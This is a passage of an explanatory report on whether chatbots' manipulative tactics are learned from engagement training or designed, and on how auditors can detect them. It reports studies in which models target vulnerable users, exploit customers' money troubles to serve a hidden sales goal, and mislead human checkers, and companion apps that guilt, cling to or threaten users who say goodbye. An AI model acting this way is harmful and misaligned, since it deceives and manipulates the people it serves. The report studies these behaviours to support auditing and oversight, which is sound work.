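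Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, later trained models on five tasks and then told them to do the opposite. As training went on, the models increasingly came up with reasons not to follow the instruction. Such reasoning is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate anyone, because models' written reasoning does not always reflect how they reach an answer, and the instructions in the therapy experiment told the model to keep asking itself why it wanted each goal.

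### Objections to the experiment

Parts of the experiment were unrealistic. The booking tool kept failing, and users who tried something risky had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. The ratings were also simulated, but they argue that only a small minority of real users would have to rate this way for the behaviour to emerge. They point out that people like validation, often rate advice before they know its consequences, and cannot see everything a chatbot does. An experiment with real users would have been expensive and, in settings such as addiction, hard to justify ethically.

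The models were also small and are now old. The team found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters but also date from 2024.

Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, since a longer conversation gives a model more chances to learn about the user, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

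### A disputed study of human raters

Williams and colleagues also cited a study with human participants. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 people to check answers to reading questions and 10 to check computer programs. The checkers had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers and faulty programs.

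| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but their mistakes were more convincing. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence for their answers to reading questions. The original's evidence was sometimes nonsensical, while the trained models' could include plausible statistics.

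Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. The training program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the reading questions could not be answered. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

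The missing text may not be the whole explanation. When the team cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The critique is also limited, because the team reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues told the team that the limited information was intentional, since human evaluators also work with incomplete information.

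Micah Carroll, who helped lead the 2024 targeting experiment and had cited the human study as support, later co-wrote this critique, so he no longer finds the study very informative. The study could not have tested targeting anyway, because the models had no information about who would check their work.

The original set-up still resembles some real services. A shopper who cannot see the stockroom lacks information, much as a reward model does when it was not given the story. A careful developer can give paid annotators the missing information, but a company that trains on its customers' ratings usually cannot give it to them. Chandna and colleagues draw a similar distinction between annotators and users, and they accept that training on user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

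### What real users reward

Better evidence about real ratings comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving system to analyse 1.5 million conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of several personal crises at once. Vulnerability isn't the same as susceptibility, but at that rate a training set of a million conversations might include about 3,300 with signs of severe vulnerability.

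In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the team looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Examples include confirming a persecution story or writing a complete script for a romantic conversation. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

Ratings also depended on whether users had noticed a problem. They were above average for conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, often with regret. Training on these ratings would discourage harm that users recognise, but it could encourage responses that leave them with false beliefs they haven't noticed.

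These are correlations, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The same users might have rated more careful replies even higher. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among up to 32 replies, and the share of risky replies barely changed. A broader reward may therefore remove much of the incentive for risky replies that raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings create, but it did not reduce those replies in this test.

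### What chatbots do with information about the user

Targeting requires information about the user, and many chatbots now store it in a memory or profile. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how several models gave personal advice with and without this history. A memory profile made three models more likely to be overly agreeable, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

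*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that systems that extract and store memories increased sycophancy more than giving the model the earlier conversation did. The extraction step was an important cause. This may be because a summary keeps a user's mistaken belief and drops the discussion around it, but the study's main comparison does not establish that.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in a larger study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised such agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

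The models were also more likely to agree inappropriately with people who seemed closed to disagreement. Without a profile, they did so in 34% of these cases, compared with 14% for people who seemed open to it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise found that human preference data favored validating replies more strongly when the user seemed less open. This is consistent with models learning to adjust to the user through training on preferences, but the team did not test that by training models on the data.

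But the same data also suggest that the general pressure towards flattery is weak, even if it is much stronger for some users. In votes by real users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, the winning reply was more agreeable than the loser 28% of the time, less agreeable 20% of the time, and equally agreeable the rest of the time. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was justified.

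These studies show that information about users changes models' behaviour, but they don't show why, because none compares a model before and after training on engagement. Their test users were students or invented characters, not people chosen for their susceptibility.

### When a model has something to sell

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, examined exploitation more directly by giving 15 models a hidden sales goal. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

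Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. The team compared each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Across the nine open models, the goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money problems than for those without, and the difference for distress was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know more.

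The models got their sales goal from an instruction and had no further training, so this is not evidence that they learned the tactic from feedback. But at the simplest level, the instruction only told them to get the customer to choose an option, and they came up on their own with the appeal to the customer's troubles. So most of these models already use a tactic that training on sales could make more common.

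GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models in the test, was the exception. It pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies under every version of the instructions. Training a model like that on sales would start from much less of this behaviour.

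## Are the emotional tactics of companion apps learned or designed?

When users say goodbye, several popular companion apps reply with guilt, neediness or a teaser, and people who receive such replies stay longer. In the hidden-goal tests, the researchers knew what caused the pressure on customers because they had written the instruction themselves. With commercial apps, outsiders see only the replies, and the published evidence does not show whether the companies asked for these tactics, rewarded them by accident or failed to remove them.

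### Goodbyes on six apps

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer datasets. Farewells were more likely in longer conversations. De Freitas points out in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which tempts a company that earns money from engagement to try to keep them there.

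The team then audited six apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and the real apps replied. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and two of the authors classified the app's reply. They collected 200 of these replies from each app.

| App | Replies with at least one manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
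| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The 37% reported in the paper's abstract is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%.

The definition of manipulation is broad. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say out of politeness. But even if replies with that tactic didn't count as manipulative, about a quarter of the five apps' replies still would. Some of these implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and others described it grabbing the user by the arm.

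### How long people stayed, and how they felt

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. The participants then sent a farewell, and the chatbot answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

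In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of both experiments and the audit.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
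| Hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five messages kept people longer than the polite goodbye. The paper's headline claim that engagement rose by up to 14 times is based on the number of messages people sent after the hook, compared with a control group that sent almost none. The hook kept people about 80 seconds longer.

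Some of that effect comes from the experiment's set-up. When the chatbot promised to say one more thing, participants who wanted to hear it had to send another message. Participants also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, and many may have had no pressing reason to leave. An extra control group that received a friendly question, such as what they were doing that evening, would have shown how much of the effect required manipulation.

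People who stayed were not necessarily enjoying themselves. The team read 250 conversations in which the participant had written at least one more message. In 75% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. About 43% of participants replied politely, 31% out of curiosity and 15% with annoyance or discomfort. One asked the chatbot, "Are you threatening me?" In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the hook raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, but enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

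De Freitas says in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are not very good at detecting manipulation in the form of a hook. In his own data, though, participants rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to quit the app. Noticing manipulation may still offer some protection. In a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity.

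These results suggest that a model rewarded for the number of messages would gain from all five tactics, including restraint, because even "No, I really have to go" counts as another message. A model rewarded for return visits should learn to prefer the hook and avoid neediness, provided that people who say they would quit actually do.

### Young adults in relationships with chatbots

The audit covered only the first reply after a short conversation. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied what happens over months. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some participants used companion apps, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

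The participants described chatbots that pushed the relationship forward, asked for reassurance and ended almost every message with a question. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him. Another woman mentioned her real boyfriend to a Character.AI companion, and the app later sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else. A third said arguments with her companion used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with him.

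In the most serious case, a chatbot threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. Another user had based the chatbot's character on someone in a book who had a mental illness. In a gentler excerpt, when a participant said she wanted to go out and meet people, her Replika encouraged her but added that she would always have it.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence supports their description of the behaviour better than their claim about design. They saw conversations that participants had selected and heard the participants' explanations, but they did not examine the companies' prompts, training data or internal decisions. They also recruited some people who had already posted about their relationships online, so the study cannot show how common these experiences are.

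### Four possible sources

At least four explanations are possible for how a companion app came to beg users to stay. Each predicts something different, which a company could check against its own records.

| Possible source | What it predicts | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The tactic was present before any engagement training, especially in romantic or dramatic roles | Earlier model versions' replies to the same goodbyes |
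| System prompt or persona | The tactic changes when the instructions or character change, even with the same model | Dated copies of the prompts and character descriptions |
| Deliberate product choice | The tactic appears at the same point across many characters, or begins with a particular release | Design documents, guidelines for annotators and staff messages |
| Optimisation on engagement | The tactic becomes more common during training, and more so when the engagement signal has more weight | Model versions from before and after, reward scores for matched replies, and A/B test logs |

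A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives its model, and a persona is the character the model plays. Either can specify a tactic outright ("be jealous") or just make it likely ("you are her possessive ex-boyfriend").

A tactic can also have more than one source. Lovers in romantic fiction often beg each other to stay, so a model may learn this kind of pleading from fiction and then use it more after training that rewards longer conversations. A product manager could request a tactic through the prompt, or notice one that training had produced and decide to keep it. Only an increase caused by optimisation would count as unrequested.

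The frequency of a tactic in a finished app is therefore weak evidence of its origin. If the model already answered 37% of goodbyes manipulatively before engagement training, training did not increase the rate. If the earlier rate was 5%, training multiplied the odds of a manipulative reply by about 11. Under the formula for the KL penalty, with β at 0.1, an increase that large would require manipulative replies to be preferred over ordinary ones in only 56% of comparisons.

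### What the goodbye messages suggest

Imitation is plausible because different companies' apps produce such similar messages. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) recorded Replika telling users that it would do anything to make them stay, and expressing jealousy of their human relationships. But the companies also face the same incentives, which could explain the similarity without imitation. The best test would be to take each app's underlying model, before the company trained it further, and give it the same goodbyes with and without the persona.

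Personas clearly matter in some cases. The character that threatened suicide had a description that may have invited such behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the auditors chose popular characters at random, so a few possessive ones could have raised an app's rate. User-made characters cannot explain Replika's 31% rate, because Replika has a single companion and the auditors created a new profile of it for each conversation. Replika's own instructions could still be responsible.

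The clearest sign of a product choice comes from outside the chat. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a dialogue box that appeared when users tried to delete a Character.AI account in 2025, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". Unlike a chatbot's reply, this looks like standard interface text, which somebody would have had to approve. A model can also write a jealous notification, but the company decides whether the app may send it. Neither example shows who, if anyone, chose how the chatbots reply when users say goodbye.

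Talkie offers a more direct clue, since its maker, MiniMax, has described an evaluation that penalises replies without a hook. That could help explain Talkie's rate of 57%, but MiniMax was describing how to keep a story interesting, not how to stop people leaving, and the evaluation may not have been in use at the time of the audit.

Of the possible explanations, optimisation on engagement is the one for which companies have the most obvious motive, but it has little direct support. If the apps had been strongly optimised to keep people after a goodbye, the most effective tactics should have become common. The audit and the experiment suggest instead that hooks and restraint kept people longest but were the rarest of the five tactics, while complaints about leaving too soon and neediness were the most common but the least effective.

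This is weak evidence against strong optimisation for that outcome, because the experiment used only one message for each tactic and regular users may respond to neediness differently from strangers. A tactic that was very rare at first can also remain rare after a large increase.

Chai also fits the optimisation theory poorly, because it has published its work on rewarding longer conversations but had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. It may have changed its methods since publishing that work. The auditors also accessed Chai through a programming interface, which may have used a different system for choosing replies than the app did.

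Flourish gave no manipulative replies out of 200, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. Its true rate of manipulative replies under the same conditions is probably below 2%. De Freitas and colleagues take this result as support for their view that a company's design goals affect how its app behaves. That is reasonable, but Flourish may also differ from the other apps in its underlying model, instructions and training, so the comparison cannot show which of these made the difference.

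The published evidence shows that the tactics exist and can prolong a conversation, but not where they come from. De Freitas and colleagues list this as a question for future research, along with whether the apps' designers know how common the tactics are.

### Why a tactic does not prove a motive

ChatGPT users disagree about whether its sycophancy, a related behaviour, was designed or learned. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Many users believed that OpenAI had made the chatbot sycophantic on purpose to keep people engaged and attract subscribers. Others blamed training on human ratings, the human writing in the training data, or users who reward praise.

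The study does not report what share of users held the business theory, and people who post about sycophancy may be more suspicious than most. One user quoted as evidence a system prompt for GPT-4o that told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. If the quotation is accurate, it shows that OpenAI requested a certain style, but not that the company wanted flattery or wrote the instruction to increase engagement.

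Researchers sometimes make a similar unsupported inference. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support. They argue that the chatbots' constant validation and failure to encourage breaks reflect commercial incentives to deepen engagement. Users' accounts can show that a chatbot was hard to leave, but not why the company built it that way.

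A company's profit motive does little to show whether it chose a behaviour deliberately or optimised for it by accident. The motive makes both more likely, because a company that earns money from engagement also has more reason to train on it. A company can profit from behaviour that nobody there chose. It can also discourage a behaviour in writing and still release a model that shows it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

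A tactic that began by accident can become a choice if the company learns of it and keeps it. The audit has been public since August 2025, so the companies it names have had good reason to check their apps' replies. If a new audit found the same rates, we still wouldn't know how the tactics began, but it would be harder to believe that the companies were unaware of them.

### Where the law looks at effects

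Whether a tactic was learned or designed matters less under some laws. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation through techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so the ban can apply without intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, lawmakers added the reference to effects during negotiations.

The article also refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* include unintended manipulation in this category. One of their examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get better feedback from people during training, which is close to this report's definition of an unrequested tactic.

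The guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. A company that found such a tactic in testing and did nothing would therefore have a weaker defence than one that tried to remove it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Most manipulative goodbyes would still probably fall outside the ban. The ban requires significant harm and a technique that seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to one they would not otherwise have made. Losing 80 seconds to a hook is unlikely to qualify. Repeated pressure on a vulnerable user might, because the assessment includes cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the people affected, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The law firm Arthur Cox's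 *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists companions designed to be engaging without manipulation or deception among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. A statement, omission or practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The Commission does not generally have to prove that the company meant to deceive, although what the company knew can affect the penalties. A companion's invented claim about a product could fit this test more easily than a plea to stay, which may pressure users without misleading them.

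Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, among other harms. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The states' safety claim depends largely on whether OpenAI's public statements matched ChatGPT's behaviour, so they may not need to show how ChatGPT acquired it.

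New laws may not cover the goodbye messages. Karpas reports that state lawmakers have introduced hundreds of bills on chatbot safety in two years, but most focus on transparency, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who studies manipulative chatbot design, says very few users are confused about this. The participants in the goodbye experiments knew they were talking to an AI, but many still stayed.

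## How can unrequested tactics be detected?

An auditor who sees only a model's output can count its influence tactics but cannot tell which ones training added. Identifying those requires a baseline for comparison, ideally the same model before optimisation. Auditors can also examine the reward model, or the user feedback behind it, for incentives to use these tactics, and follow up with users later to check for harm.

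### Comparing the model before and after training

The auditor gives the reference model and the optimised model the same prompts and collects many outputs from each. The auditor then removes anything that shows which model wrote which output, shuffles the outputs, and has reviewers label the tactics in them. The reviewers aren't told the source because someone who expects a model trained on clicks to be pushy may read pressure into an ordinary sentence.

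This measures an increase directly, but only for tactics on the auditor's list. An auditor checking for the 42 tactics from the Old Bailey experiment would have had no reason to count misplaced goodbyes, which Meta AI learned from heart reactions.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find changes without a list of what to look for. The method groups similar prompts and collects responses from the two models being compared. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes a difference between them. Another language model then scores how well new responses fit the description, without knowing which model wrote them. The method keeps the description only if the scores separate the two models, and applies a correction that limits the expected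 share of false discoveries to 5%.

Pope and colleagues tested the method by telling one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and leaving the other copy alone. In every run, at least one validated description matched the assigned persona, even though the team used only prompts written for other personas.

A persona that affects most answers is much easier to find than a tactic that appears in one advert out of 100. At that rate, a random sample of 20 outputs has only an 18% chance of including an example. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a more thorough search, in which a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses to 1,000 real user prompts and then groups the ones that recur. A tactic used 1% of the time would still appear in only about ten of those pairs, and could get lost among thousands of differences in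 style.

Any such comparison also depends on the prompts. Standard sycophancy tests missed the targeting that Williams and colleagues had trained into their models because the test prompts contained no user profiles. Auditors should use a sample of the product's real prompts, including whatever information the model normally receives about the user.

### When the judge model is wrong

People cannot label hundreds of thousands of messages, so auditors often use a judge model. Suppose that 1% of messages contain a tactic, and that the judge catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For 10,000 messages, the results would be:

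| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the tactic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not contain it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are correct, or about 14%. The flagged share of messages is 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the flagged share would rise only to 6.5%, so a large change in the model could look like a small one.

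A human-checked sample can correct this. Suppose people check all 575 flagged messages and a random 1,000 of the others. They confirm 80 of the flags and find two missed cases, which suggests about 19 misses among all 9,425 unflagged messages. The estimated total is therefore 99 messages, or 1.0% of the 10,000. Because the sample contained only two misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.5%, but the team has had to check only 1,575 messages.

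Another option is to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the usual formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags (0.80 here), and specificity is the share of other messages that it does not flag (0.95). The formula gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75, or 1%.

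For a rare tactic, this result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. Suppose the judge checks 200 messages without the tactic and, by chance, wrongly flags eight instead of the expected ten. The measured false-positive rate would be 4% instead of 5%, and the formula would put the tactic's rate at 2.3% instead of 1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore recommends checking many messages that do not contain the rare content.

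The formula also fails if the judge flags nothing, because no adjustment to a count of zero can recover the missed defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations with AI agents in which a judge raised no flags but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

When an auditor compares two models, the judge's error rates may differ between them. Suppose training halves the rate of false urgency from 1% to 0.5% but makes the adverts punchier, so the judge's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 6%. An auditor who reused the old error rates would estimate the new rate at 1.8% and conclude that false urgency had nearly doubled.

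Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Judge models graded two other models' answers to biology questions, and applying the same correction to both models' results gave a confident result in the wrong direction. One judge's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.38 for one model's answers but only 1.09 for the other's, compared with 1 for guessing. An audit of training therefore needs human-checked outputs from both the reference model and the optimised one.

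### Testing the reward model with paired texts

Auditors can test whether training would reward a tactic without running the training. They take an advert, write a second version that differs only in having a deadline, and score both with the reward model. Repeating this for several hundred adverts gives the average score difference and its spread.

The formula for the KL penalty can convert the difference into a rough forecast. If a deadline adds 0.5 points to an advert's score and β is 0.2, training should multiply the odds of a deadline by exp(0.5/0.2), or about 12. A tactic that appeared in 5% of adverts would then appear in 39%. The spread of scores also matters, because strong optimisation favours a tactic's best-scoring examples.

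Changing only one thing in a text is hard. A language model asked to add a deadline to an advert may also correct the grammar or make the tone more cheerful, and those changes affect the score. *RATE* (2024) describes a fix that uses two rewrites. The language model first adds the deadline, then removes it from the rewritten text. The auditor compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so most of the unintended changes appear in both and cancel out.

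Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used this procedure in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) to test for sycophancy, vagueness, jargon, length and list formatting. They tested four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges, and collected three human opinions on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models preferred sycophantic replies about as often as people did. The commercial models chose them 75–85% of the time, while people chose them about 50% of the time.

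Human opinions help to show whether people like a tactic or the reward model has wrongly predicted that they do. Bharadwaj and colleagues found clear errors for vagueness and jargon, where the reward models' preferences differed from those of most people on more than half of the pairs.

The team did not test deadlines or other sales tactics, but the same procedure would work for them. The procedure cannot show whether the model would produce a given tactic, and it may miss tactics that work only in combination, such as a deadline that scores well only next to a discount.

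### Searching for tactics nobody listed

A sparse autoencoder can suggest features that an auditor has not thought of. It starts with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The autoencoder is a small neural network that turns the embedding into a set of feature scores, then tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

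Here e is the embedding, z is the set of feature scores and ê is the rebuilt embedding. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative scores to zero. The network learns W and b by minimizing the squared distance between e and ê.

"Sparse" means that only a few features are active for each text. This tends to make each feature correspond to a recognisable idea. A language model then compares texts in which a feature is strong with texts in which it is weak, and writes a short description of the feature.

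*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applied this method, called HypotheSAEs, to Upworthy's headline experiments to find features that predicted which of two headlines for the same story would get more clicks. Of the 20 features selected, 15 still predicted clicks in headlines not used in the search, compared with at most five for each of three other methods. Headlines that mentioned being surprised, shocked or unprepared won about 16 percentage points more often than those that did not. Headlines that asked the reader a direct question won about 12 points less often than those that did not.

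This search uses only the click data, so a developer can run it before training a generator. The researchers whose click-trained model came to overuse "shocking" could have used it to anticipate the problem.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied seven datasets in which people chose between two responses, usually written by language models but in one dataset taken from Reddit comments. They trained autoencoders on the difference between the two responses in each pair, using 32 features per dataset. These features captured about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. In votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request was associated with a win rate 31 points lower. In another dataset, optimistic responses that left out criticism had a win rate 12 points higher, which is a reason for anyone training on that data to check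 for unwarranted optimism.

These are correlations, and the descriptions can mislead. In the same dataset as the optimistic responses, those that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. The team found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, so the annotators did not necessarily dislike it. A reward model trained on those choices could still learn to penalise it everywhere. The data also cannot reveal preferences about features that never vary. For example, if both responses in every pair flatter the user, the choices cannot show whether people prefer flattery.

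Researchers can also search the reward model directly. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines the internal features of a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find those that raise or lower its score most. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for 50 scored pairs and combines them into six possible ways to exploit a reward model. Auditors can then test such suggestions with paired texts.

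Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. But an autoencoder with only 32 features may not have one for a tactic that appears in one message out of 100. An autoencoder given only the text also cannot distinguish a false "only two left" from a true one, because the words are the same.

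### The same request from different users

Auditors can test for targeting by sending the same request with pairs of invented user profiles that differ in one trait, such as whether the user usually trusts the chatbot's advice or checks it. They collect several replies for each profile from both the reference model and the optimised model. If the optimised model's replies differ more between the two profiles than the reference model's do, training has probably taught it to treat those users differently.

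Counting a tactic separately for each user profile can reveal a pattern that an overall count would almost certainly miss. In the earlier worked example, training raised a tactic from 5% to 89% of replies to susceptible users and lowered it to 4% for everyone else. With twenty replies per profile, an auditor would see about 18 uses of the tactic with the susceptible user and about one with the other. The overall rate rose only from 5% to 5.8%, and an auditor would need about 12,500 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

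Matched profiles reveal only how a model responds to the traits that the auditor varies, and Williams and colleagues showed that a model can respond to a detail as arbitrary as a favourite colour. Feedback data may help auditors choose which traits to vary. In one dataset, Movva and colleagues measured how much annotators differed in their preferences for each feature of a response. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A company could run the same analysis for flattery, find out which users reward it most, and build test profiles from the traits those users share.

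### Comparison groups in live products

Companies can also keep a random group of users on the reference model and compare them with users of the optimised model over several months. Refunds, complaints and later surveys about regret can show harm that clicks and immediate ratings miss. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, users gave two chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, and only their later regret showed a difference between the two.

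The comparison group should stay on the same version throughout. If the company moves it to the winner of each A/B test, every comparison will measure only the effect of the latest update and miss a gradual build-up.

Refunds per purchase can be misleading, because a pushier advert may attract different buyers. A better measure is the number of purchases customers keep divided by the number of people assigned to the model, including those who bought nothing, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable. If 1.8% of visitors normally buy something and keep it, a company would need about 270,000 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.7%.

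Delayed outcomes such as complaints and refunds don't reveal harm that customers never discover. Someone who believed a false warning that stock was low and likes the product has no reason to complain. A higher refund rate also isn't enough to identify a tactic, since the optimised model might be giving worse sizing information.

### What outsiders can test

Independent researchers can seldom use these methods in full, because companies hold most of the necessary material.

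| Method | What an outsider needs from the company |
|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | The reference model, system prompt and typical user prompts |
| Paired texts | The reward model |
| Search for unlisted features | Logged ratings, clicks or preference comparisons |
| Matched users | A way to set the user's profile or memory |
| Live comparison group | Random assignment, and records of refunds and complaints |

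Outsiders can save a public model's replies to fixed prompts and repeat the prompts after each update. Comparing the replies may reveal that a tactic has become more common, but the company may have changed the system prompt, the training data and the reward at the same time. Without training logs, outsiders cannot tell which of these changes caused the increase.

More often, outsiders give a set of standard prompts to many models. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has 660 prompts designed to bring out six "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users). The study tested 14 models, all now old, from five companies, and three judge models labelled the 9,240 responses.

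| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when rewriting or summarising it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation or advice on crime, for example | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
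| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views dishonestly | 13% |

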